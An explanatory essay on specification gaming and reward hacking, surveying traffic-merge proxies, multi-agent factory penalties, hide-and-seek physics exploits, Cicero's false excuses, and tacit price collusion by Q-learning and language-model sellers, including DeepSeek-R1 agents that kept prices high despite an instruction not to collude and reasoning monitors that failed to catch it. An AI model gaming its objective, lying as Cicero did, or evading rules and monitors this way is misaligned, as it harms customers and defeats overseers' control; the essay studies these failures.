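Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit a bad proxy more. Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the merging task, small networks let the automated cars join the motorway and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road, which increased the proxy reward and reduced the true reward. This is specification gaming rather than incompetence, because the small networks learned to merge and the larger ones did better on the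 objective they were trained on.

This abrupt change is what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a threshold of capability at which an agent's behavior changes in kind and its true reward drops sharply. Of the nine proxies they built, five led to a fall in true reward. Four of those falls were phase transitions, three of them in traffic. One of the three traffic proxies used mean speed, another measured speed only near the merge, and the third put too small a penalty on changing lanes. A fourth traffic proxy put too small a penalty on acceleration but did not lead to a fall in true reward, so a badly weighted penalty is not always exploitable. An engineer who had tested only small networks on the mean-speed proxy would have seen sensible merging and had little warning of how a larger network would behave.

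Pan and colleagues acknowledge that network size is an imperfect measure of capability, so they also varied other things. In traffic, they changed the action resolution by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. With ε = 1, an acceleration of 0.37 becomes 0, while with ε = 0.1 it becomes 0.4. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the result for network size, because the extra precision didn't increase the proxy reward.

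They varied the quality of observations only in a simulated pandemic, where a policy sets the level of social distancing. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out the political cost. When increased random testing gave the policy better information, its proxy reward showed no clear trend and its true reward tended to fall slightly. In an Atari game with too small a penalty on jerky movement, longer training raised both rewards at first, then lowered the true reward.

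Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared the actions of the policy under test with those a trusted policy, usually a small network, would choose in the same situations. The researchers measured how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%. On 23 policies trained for mean speed in the merge, seven of them problematic, three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. They did better on some other tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one. If designers used such a detector as a penalty during training, agents would learn to evade it, so Pan and colleagues say it would have to withstand deliberate attack.

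### Staying close to human driving

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a trusted policy to prevent reward hacking instead of detecting it. They think the strict definition of hackability rules out nearly every useful proxy. They argue that a designer who chooses mean speed is imagining normal driving, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that some base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than that base policy.

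Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy for the merge is a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. In the human-like traffic it produces, mean speed and the true reward correlate positively when compared moment by moment. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the merge, the only one among their environments, but they compared the two rewards over whole runs of the policies they were training. A correlation measured on one kind of driving is evidently weak evidence about another kind.

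The method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), penalises a policy for spending its time differently from the base policy:

maximise R(π) − λ × √χ²

Here R(π) is the expected proxy reward, and χ² measures the difference between the two policies:

χ² = sum over all situations of (new share − base share)² / base share

A situation is a state together with the action taken in it, and its share is the discounted fraction of time that a policy spends there. Because the formula divides by the base share, a change in the time spent in a rare situation raises χ² more than the same change in a common one. Suppose human-like drivers spend 1% of their time stopped on the slip road, and the new policy spends 50%. If everything else counts as one situation, χ² is 0.49²/0.01 + 0.49²/0.99, or about 24.3, and its square root is 4.9. The square root would be only about 1 if the base policy split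 its time equally between two situations and the new policy moved 49% of its time from one to the other. In practice nobody can list every situation, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and estimate χ² from its output.

In the merge, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28, in thousands. Training on mean speed without the penalty brought this down to a median of −57.38 over five runs, about 25 times as bad. Training on the true reward, which a real designer could not do, gave −0.93. The best version of ORPO reached −1.15, which closes about five-sixths of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The result depended strongly on the penalty weight:

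| Penalty weight λ | Median true reward (thousands) | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |

At the lowest weight in the table, the penalty hardly helped. Doubling the weight fixed the typical run, but the huge standard deviation means that at least one of the five runs still went badly wrong. At the highest weight, the policy lost much of its improvement over the base policy. The −1.15 figure comes from whichever of the tested weights scored best on the true reward. A designer who can't measure commuting times would have to choose the weight some other way. The theory suggests a weight based on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, but calculating r also takes some knowledge of the true reward.

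Laidlaw and colleagues also tested penalties on differences in action, which compare what two policies do in the same situation, as Pan and colleagues' detectors did. In principle, these penalties can miss a lot, because small differences at each step can add up to a very different result. For example, a driver who is always slightly more reluctant to accelerate may never leave the slip road. In the merge, however, the best penalty of this kind reached −1.29, almost as good as ORPO. The gap between the two methods was much larger in a simulation of insulin dosing, where ORPO improved on the base policy and penalties on actions never did.

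ORPO has a guarantee, but it is relative to the base policy. With both improvements measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments no policy improves the proxy that much, even though a better policy exists. The formula also assumes that the new policy enters only situations that the base policy encounters. Blocking the slip road is easy to penalise because human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. If the base policy had imitated drivers who often did, the penalty for stopping would have been small.

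Researchers have since tried to loosen this dependence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO relies on one fixed proxy and guarantees little in the worst case. They train a policy against the least favourable reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and report better worst-case results than ORPO in five environments. They still need a reference policy, and in situations that policy never reaches, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward might be. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, don't use a reference policy. Before an agent learns from a surprising new experience, their method predicts how its policy would change, and discards the experience if the change would be for the worse by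 the agent's current estimate of value. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and they tested it in gridworlds and robot-control tasks, not in traffic.

### A factory with an emergency signal

The traffic merge had one learned policy and a proxy that didn't measure waiting. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) studies several learning agents that are penalised for every violation. Its simulated factory is a five-by-five grid of machines. Up to eight agents each carry an item from an entrance on the left to an exit on the right. Each item needs four tasks done at suitable machines along the way, in two pairs, with the first pair done before the second. At each step an agent can move to a neighbouring cell, join the queue for a machine or stay where it is. Most cells have room for only one agent, so agents must share the machines and the paths between them.

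The factory's rules tell agents to use only the machines they need, to stay on the marked paths, to avoid collisions, and to freeze while an emergency signal is on. Ritz and colleagues compare seven reward schemes:

| Scheme | Reward | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | 5 per finished item | 0.1 per step |
| r1 | 1 per finished task | 0.1 per step |
| r2 | As r1 | As r1, plus 0.2 for machine use |
| r3 | As r1 | As r1, plus 0.1 for leaving the path |
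| r4 | As r1 | As r1, plus 0.4 for a collision |
| r5 | As r1 | All of the above, plus 1 for ignoring the emergency signal |
| rx | As r1 | Starts with the step and path penalties and adds the rest of r5's during training |

Only the emergency rule conflicts with the goal of finishing quickly. An agent that queues at the wrong machine gets its item back unchanged, and one that tries to leave the path or enter a full cell stays where it is. These violations waste time, and every scheme already subtracts 0.1 per step, so an agent gains nothing from them even under r1. But the simulation lets agents ignore the emergency signal and keep working. An agent that freezes for one step loses 0.1, so under r1 it does better to keep moving. Under r5, ignoring the signal brings an extra penalty of 1, ten times the loss from the delay. Because the simulator detects every violation, this penalty is large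 enough to deter agents from moving.

Ritz and colleagues trained ten networks for each condition, over 5,000 episodes of at most 50 steps. With four agents, r0 failed because the reward for a finished item came too rarely for the agents to learn from. Small penalties were enough to minimise wrong machine use and departures from the path, but collisions needed a larger one. The machine penalty also slowed the agents, more so as it increased. r5, which combined all the penalties, reduced violations with both four and eight agents but slowed only the group of eight. The gradual scheme rx reduced violations nearly as much as r5 and let the eight agents finish sooner, although how much sooner depended on the learning algorithm.

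The emergency signal appeared only in a test with six agents. Under r5, the agents learned to obey it but did not finish all their items within the 50 steps. Under rx, which added the remaining penalties about halfway through training, they kept violations low and finished in reasonable time.

### Gaming or imperfect learning

The violations that remained in the factory look like imperfect learning. Using the wrong machine, leaving the path and colliding with another agent all lower an agent's score under every scheme, so an agent that does these things is failing at its stated objective. Ritz and colleagues attribute the violations left under r1 to limited training time. Ignoring the emergency signal under r1 would be an exploit, since the agent would gain time by breaking a rule that its reward leaves out. However, their emergency test compared only r5 and rx, which both penalise ignoring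 the signal.

The agents under r5 were not gaming their penalties either, because they missed a policy that would have scored higher. An agent that did nothing for 50 steps would violate no rule but would lose 5 points in step penalties. One that finished its four tasks in 30 steps would earn 4 points, lose 3 for the steps and at most 0.8 for using the four machines, and end slightly above zero. The agents under rx found a policy that also scores better under r5, since rx ends with the same penalties. Ritz and colleagues suggest that some penalties hamper exploration if they apply from the start. An untrained agent that tries machines at random loses points for each attempt before it has learned that finishing tasks earns a reward.

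Ritz and colleagues trained some agents on individual rewards and others on a shared team reward, using the algorithms VDN and QMIX for the shared reward. With eight agents, QMIX always produced more violations than individual training, while VDN produced fewer under r1 and more under r5. Because the agents shared both gains and penalties, the difficulty of identifying which agent caused a violation is a more likely explanation for the increases than a diluted penalty.

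Choosing the size of a fixed penalty is hard even for a single agent. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022), an agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off lava 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues tried seven penalty weights for each rule, and only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did the task well. When they added a rule against running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked. They trained only one agent per combination, so chance may explain some of the failures. They instead propose setting a limit on how often the agent may break each rule and letting the algorithm adjust the weights.

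Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints and their weights. An automatic method sets the weights, which might have helped the factory agents under r5. In the merge, it could enforce a limit on blocking the slip road, but a designer would first have to foresee the blockage and define it to include a car crawling at 1 metre per second.

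## Hide-and-seek between competing agents

Exploits are even harder to foresee when agents compete, because each side keeps learning, which changes what the other can gain. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The researchers added one penalty, for leaving the play area, but the agents found several other unplanned ways to use the simulator.

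### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena has randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes, and two ramps. An agent can move in any direction, turn, grab an object just in front of it, or lock that object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, during which the seekers can't move and no agent scores. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders gain 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite score. No agent earns points for touching a box or a ramp.

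Hiders who stay out of sight throughout therefore finish with 144 points, and the seekers with −144. If the seekers take 40 steps to get into the hiders' shelter and then keep at least one hider in view for the other 104, the seekers finish with 104 − 40 = 64 points.

The agents learned by self-play, always playing against opponents that were learning too. Baker told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that the agents played about 4,000 games in parallel and finished within five days. They played nearly 500 million games in total.

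### The penalty for leaving the play area

Some of the random arenas had no outer walls, so agents could leave. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to any agent that went too far outside a square 18 metres wide. If the simulator applies this penalty at every step, as it does the other rewards, a hider that strays too far loses ten times as much per step as it can earn by staying hidden.

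According to the captions of OpenAI's videos, reproduced by the technology site Packt Hub, hiders trained without the penalty learned in rare cases to pick up a box and run away with it endlessly. A hider that keeps a box between itself and the seekers scores a point at every step, however far away it is. Baker and colleagues saw similar behavior in simplified arenas with no walls and one agent on each side, where hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. Agents in those arenas developed only two successive strategies, compared with six in the full game.

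Running away is the clearest case of specification gaming in the experiment. The designers wanted the game to stay in the arena, but the hiders scored well by leaving it. The penalty addressed this, but in the main version of the game it depended only on the agents' own positions. In a simpler version, the researchers also penalised agents for taking an object out of the arena.

### Three exploits of the physics

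The most famous exploit is box surfing. The hiders had learned to drag both ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building a shelter out of boxes. The researchers expected this to end the contest because the seekers could no longer bring a ramp to the shelter, and the boxes were too high to climb without one. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp onto the box, grab the box beneath them and ride it to the shelter.

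A person standing on a crate can't ride it across the floor by walking, because pushing themselves forward pushes the crate backward. In the simulator, an agent moves by a force applied directly to it, with no push back on anything else, whether or not it is touching the ground. Grabbing the box ties it to the agent, so the same force moves both. The designers had in effect assumed that agents would move only by walking on the floor.

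The reward made the ride worthwhile. If the ride takes 60 steps, the seekers lose 60 points on the way and gain 84 once they can see into the shelter, for a total of 24 instead of −144.

Hiders found an exploit that let them remove the ramps from the arena. The designers had relied on the outer walls to keep objects in, but according to Benson, hiders could push a ramp through a wall at certain angles. Packt Hub attributes this to the simulator's contact physics, which calculates what happens when solid objects touch. Seekers need a ramp to climb into a shelter or onto a box, so removing both ramps defends against both climbing and surfing. The hiders also incur no boundary penalty as long as they stay inside the arena themselves.

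Seekers found a third exploit, also in the contact physics. A seeker that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch itself upward, which gave it another way over the walls of a shelter. This helped because seekers earned 2 points more for each step with a hider in view than for a step without one.

The evidence is stronger for box surfing than for the two ramp exploits. Box surfing appeared in the main experiment, which Baker and colleagues ran three times, and they tracked it by measuring how far the boxes moved. They provide descriptions and videos of the ramp exploits but no figures for how often they happened.

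### Why competition finds loopholes

The simulator had all of these quirks from the first game. Whether an agent gained by using one depended on what its opponents were doing, which kept changing. The order in which strategies emerged in the main experiment shows this. The first five figures below come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

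| Games played so far | New strategy | What made it worth learning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run | The basic reward |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes | Seekers catch sight of hiders who only run |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in with ramps | Shelters block the view |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge | Seekers use ramps |
| 380 million | Seekers surf on boxes | Ramps no longer reach the shelter |
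| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes too | Seekers surf |

The hiders made the surfing loophole valuable by locking the ramps away, which closed the easier route. If a seeker had discovered surfing at 105 million games, when ramps were still free to move, training would have led it back to using ramps. With the illustrative numbers used above, climbing in with a ramp is worth 64 points and surfing only 24. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, the alternative to surfing was worth −144 points.

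In the traffic merge, the other drivers never learned, so the best exploit stayed the same throughout training. In hide-and-seek, a designer who checked the seekers after 110 million games would have seen sensible behavior and missed the exploit that appeared 270 million games later. At that stage, even the researchers believed the agents had run out of new strategies.

The long gap also shows that an incentive alone isn't enough for agents to learn an exploit. Surfing takes several steps in the right order, and only the last earns a reward. Scale mattered even for the earlier strategies. When Baker and colleagues cut the experience in each training update from 64,000 short segments of play to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never got as far as locking the ramps.

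Another comparison supports the idea that competition directs the search. The researchers trained some agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. When that reward was based on everything an agent could observe, the agents moved around less and moved the boxes much less. However, this experiment measured movement rather than exploits.

Competition can also close a loophole. The hiders blocked box surfing by learning to lock the boxes, without any change to the simulator. But they did so only because surfing hurt them, and an opponent would have no reason to block an exploit that harmed only the designer. Locking the boxes also didn't fully work. The hiders' reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues doubt that further competition in this environment would produce a seventh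 strategy.

### A boundary penalty that hiders worked around

A less well-known experiment in the same paper tests a penalty more directly. Seekers earn 3 points for each of 50 pieces of food they collect from the middle of the arena, and hiders lose the same amount. There are three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes. The seekers can't move during the preparation phase, which is the first 100 of 200 steps, and the hiders can't move for the last 60. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers added a penalty of 1 for getting too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase.

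The hiders ignored the food and trapped the seekers. During the preparation phase, the seekers could not move, but the rules allowed the hiders to move them. The hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes before the penalty took effect.

Baker and colleagues then varied the penalty:

| Penalty for being near the wall | Training steps before trapping emerged | How the hiders did it |
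|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stays in the corner with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | The hiders trap the seekers and get out |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | The hiders stay in the middle and push the seekers with a long box |

In the last version, the hiders obeyed the penalty by keeping away from the wall, but they used a box to reach where they could not go themselves. Each extension of the penalty doubled the time the agents needed to learn the trap, and none led them to build the fort. A rule against moving a seeker during the preparation phase would have addressed the trap directly, but the researchers had not expected the trap and called it "completely surprising".

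Trapping the seekers protects the food, which was the hiders' stated task. The penalty didn't produce the behavior the designers intended, but it is harder to say whether that makes the trap an exploit or a clever solution.

### Ingenuity or gaming

The researchers present box surfing as one of six strategies that show how competition leads agents to use tools, but in the paper's closing discussion they list it with running away and the physics exploits as "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." According to Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, he also said that such unexpected behavior could be a safety problem in more complex environments, but he hoped it could help solve difficult problems.

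Krakovna and colleagues say that a loophole is a good sign when the purpose is to test a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to achieve its objective, but a failure when the purpose is to get a task done. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum from Move 37, an unconventional move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to the robot arm that flipped its Lego block. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

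Surfing is a legitimate move in the game, because it achieves the seekers' goal of finding hiders and no rule forbade riding on a box. It becomes specification gaming if the designer wants behavior that would work outside the simulator. A robot that had learned to surf would score well in training, but in a real room it would climb onto a crate and stay where it was. Move 37 doesn't have this problem, because the rules of Go define the whole game, whereas a physics simulator stands in for the real world.

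The hiders keep ramps away from the shelter either by locking them at the edge of the arena or by pushing them through the wall. Both defences have the same result, but they differ in what the designers intended. The designers built the lock for this purpose, whereas pushing a ramp through the wall exploits a fault in a wall they meant to be solid.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend rewriting flawed rewards but repairing environments that have missing constraints, though they admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. Surfing fits the second description. A penalty for standing on a box would also punish seekers who climb over a shelter from a ramp, and it wouldn't prevent launching. Designers could instead change the physics so that agents can't push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding, which would remove surfing without affecting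 climbing. But Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem with simulator bugs is a false assumption that the designer never noticed making, and fixing one bug leaves the other assumptions in place.

### Keeping a rule by staying silent

A similar gap appeared in a later system, Meta AI's Cicero (2022), which played the negotiation game Diplomacy. Players command the armies of European powers, make alliances by talking, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Cicero negotiated in ordinary language under the constraint that its messages match its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, describes its behavior in *AI Finds A Way*.

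When Cicero planned to betray a player, it generated possible messages that were honest about its intentions. A second filter then rejected all of them because sending them would be strategically harmful, so Cicero sent nothing. If it was still working with a player it had just annoyed, it often opened the next round by apologising for not seeing their message in time. This excuse was false, but the honesty rule covered only plans, not past messages. Players often accepted the excuse unless Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

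The designers built the filter that produced the silence, and Zijlstra thinks the excuse came from the human games in the training data, so Cicero did not have to discover the loophole unaided during training. He also says the honesty rule was there for strategic reasons, because players stop trusting a frequent liar. To keep Cicero from ever misleading anyone, the rule would have had to cover false excuses and misleading silences as well as false plans.

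## Pricing agents and rules against collusion

Competition law has a gap similar to the one in Cicero's honesty rule. It is meant to keep prices competitive, but it mainly penalises agreements between sellers to keep prices high. The true cost is the extra money that customers pay, while the recorded cost is evidence of an agreement, such as emails between rivals. Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other's prices, which economists call tacit collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) notes that tacit collusion is largely legal in the major economies, although it can do as much harm as an explicit agreement. One reason it is legal is that lawyers and economists have thought it very hard for independent human sellers to sustain. Raising the fine for agreements doesn't deter tacit collusion,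 because there is no agreement to detect.

### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two sellers set their prices every day. If both compete, each earns 1 a day, and if both charge a high price, each earns 1.5. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 2 that day. If the sellers set prices only once, each would gain by undercutting, so neither would charge the high price.

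Repetition changes this. Suppose each seller charges the high price until somebody undercuts, and then competes forever. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned tomorrow, so that a patient seller has a δ close to 1. A seller facing such a rival can expect these totals:

keep the price high: 1.5 + 1.5δ + 1.5δ² + … = 1.5 / (1 − δ)

undercut today: 2 + δ + δ² + … = 2 + δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

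1.5 ≥ 2 × (1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ, so δ ≥ 0.5

At δ = 0.5 both totals are 3. At δ = 0.9 the high price is worth 15 and undercutting only 11. Undercutting gains 0.5 today and loses 0.5 on every later day, so a seller that weights later days heavily enough won't do it. A milder punishment deters undercutting only at a higher δ. If the rival competes for only two days and then returns to the high price, the condition becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.62.

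In this arrangement, the rival penalizes a seller for competing, but the law doesn't penalize it for charging a high price. Neither seller has to state the threat or carry it out. The calculation shows that high prices can last once both sellers behave this way, but not that sellers will start behaving this way, since two sellers that always compete also have no reason to change.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

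Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning agents would find such strategies unaided. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each period the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

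new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate. The agent usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes.

In the main version of the market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each chooses from 15 prices, and the state is both sellers' prices in the previous period, so each table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them, and some customers buy nothing. If each seller maximised only its immediate profit, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist owning both would charge about 1.93. Under Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, each seller earns 1.51 times the competitive profit at the monopoly price, and the best one-period undercut earns 1.85 times the competitive profit. The derivation above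 gives a threshold of (1.85 − 1.51) / (1.85 − 1), or 0.4, which matches the figure they report. They set δ at 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the agents captured. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the agents captured an average of between 70% and 90% of the gap, putting profits about 36% to 46% above the competitive level. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and they could not communicate.

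High prices alone don't prove collusion, because an agent may simply have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which Q-learning sellers restricted output even though they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so they could not have been deterring anyone. To rule out this explanation, Calvano and colleagues let the agents settle, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

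Other checks support the same conclusion. When δ fell to 0.35, just below the threshold, the captured share dropped to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for about 12% by itself. Agents with no memory of past prices also earned little extra. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The agents were therefore competent, and their customers paid higher prices as a result. Unlike in the earlier cases, the agents' reward contained no penalty for collusion. They were maximising profit, not searching for a way round competition law, and the most profitable strategy they found happened to leave no evidence of the kind that competition law relies on.

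### The objection that learning takes too long

At a typical setting, the agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If each period lasted five minutes, that would take eight years, and no firm would let a half-trained program set its prices for that long.

Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise well before the agents settle, and that firms would train their programs in simulation first. To test how much training would carry over, they paired trained agents with unfamiliar ones. The captured share fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the agents had learned was specific to their old rival. The share then recovered much of the loss, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took.

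Experiments with language models are a stronger reply, because the models are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a GPT-4 agent set prices for each of the two sellers in nearly the same market. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent read its notes from earlier periods and the prices, its own sales and its own profits for up to the last 100 periods, then set a price. The agents could not communicate and were not told that the rival was a program.

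Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. One also told it not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

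Over 21 runs with each prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in the last 50 periods. Prices were much higher with the profitability prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the profitability prompt also said that a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting prompt did not work by teaching agents something new. Fish and colleagues report that the findings held when they added noise, made the sellers unequal, paired different kinds of agent and switched to the newer GPT-5.2.

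### What keeps the prices high

The agents' notes give some evidence of motive. Fish and colleagues split them into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profitability prompt. Because such sentences are rare, Fish and colleagues also tested whether they affect prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence such as a warning to avoid drastic price drops. When the agent chose again, it set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and this response was stronger with the profitability prompt.

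This shows that worry about price wars can raise prices, but not that the rival would start one. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that prices move together even when each seller maximises only its current profit. In this market, when a rival cuts its price, such a seller cuts its own by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much. Tran and Yu therefore applied Calvano and colleagues' test to language models. They copied a running market, gave both copies the same random draws, forced one seller to cut its price in one copy, and compared how the other seller behaved in each.

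When a rival cut its price, Q-learning agents responded with a cut 1.3 times as large. Of nine untrained language-model sellers, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, by matching it almost exactly, and only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Most agents that wrote about price wars never took part in one. Many of the models other than GPT-5.2 seemed to follow fixed numerical rules. Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which should make no difference to a seller that understands its market, but the small model Qwen3-8B went from pricing well above the monopoly level to pricing roughly at it.

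Some high prices thus result from poor pricing by the model. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B, before any training, charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. Its customers would overpay, but this isn't specification gaming, because the model was failing at its own objective.

Tran and Yu then trained Qwen3-0.6B with reinforcement learning against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one. Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high but never to punish price cuts. Against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu paired each of the last two agents with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. Either seller in the pair that never punished cuts could have gained by cutting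 its price. In the other pair, matching made large cuts unprofitable, but cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and a 10% cut was unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

A regulator that saw only prices and profits could not tell these pairs apart, but they may need different remedies. A single new seller willing to undercut could break up the pair that never punishes, while the other pair would respond to the undercutting.

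### How much depends on the algorithm

Tran and Yu's results support the objection that collusion depends on the pricing algorithm. Their small language models priced competitively after training against themselves, whereas Q-learning agents trained together colluded. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work in which other learning methods reach the competitive outcome when sellers choose quantities. The choice of language model matters too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeats Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profitability prompt again led to higher prices, but only about 5% of its runs exceeded the monopoly price. The undercutting prompt produced prices slightly below the competitive level on average.

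Calvano and colleagues can reply that their agents colluded in a wide range of settings, although they accept that they tested one family of algorithms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that simple simulations probably understate the risk, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable demand, which help sellers coordinate. But real markets also have newcomers. When Calvano and colleagues let a second or third seller enter and leave at random, the captured share fell below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. The experiments show that ordinary methods can produce collusion without agreement, but they don't measure how common it is.

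### What the law covers now

Officials have made clear that using an algorithm is no defence. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice told companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues. But enforcement has concentrated on software and data that competitors share. In November 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Global Antitrust Enforcement Priorities*, the Department of Justice reached a settlement that stops a property-management software company from using competitors' sensitive data to set rents. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to limit competition, as Brumfield explains in *California Trains Its Sights on Algorithmic Collusion*. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that on 2 March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)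 announced an investigation into whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through another company's pricing tool. Fines in the UK can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). All these measures target agreements or exchanges of information, but the sellers in the experiments neither made agreements nor exchanged information.

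### Instructions and monitoring

In the pricing experiments in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, sellers run by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 kept prices high even when told not to collude. This is closer to specification gaming than anything the Q-learning agents did, because the DeepSeek-R1 sellers had been given the constraint and still broke it in substance. The instruction may even make matters worse for a regulator, because prices stay high and the firm can produce the prompt as evidence that it meant to compete.

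*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different market, in which two sellers choose how much of several goods to produce. It found that language-model sellers divide the goods between them without being told to, so that each faces less competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a written ban in such a market and found no reliable improvement across 90 runs.

Another option is to read the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine language models and concluded that such monitoring isn't enough alone, because how honestly a model described its reasoning did not predict how much it colluded. In the DeepSeek-R1 experiments, researchers steered the agents towards very collusive or very competitive pricing, and another language model could not detect the difference in their reasoning. A penalty on suspicious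 reasoning could therefore change what agents write without changing their prices.

### Sanctions and new competitors

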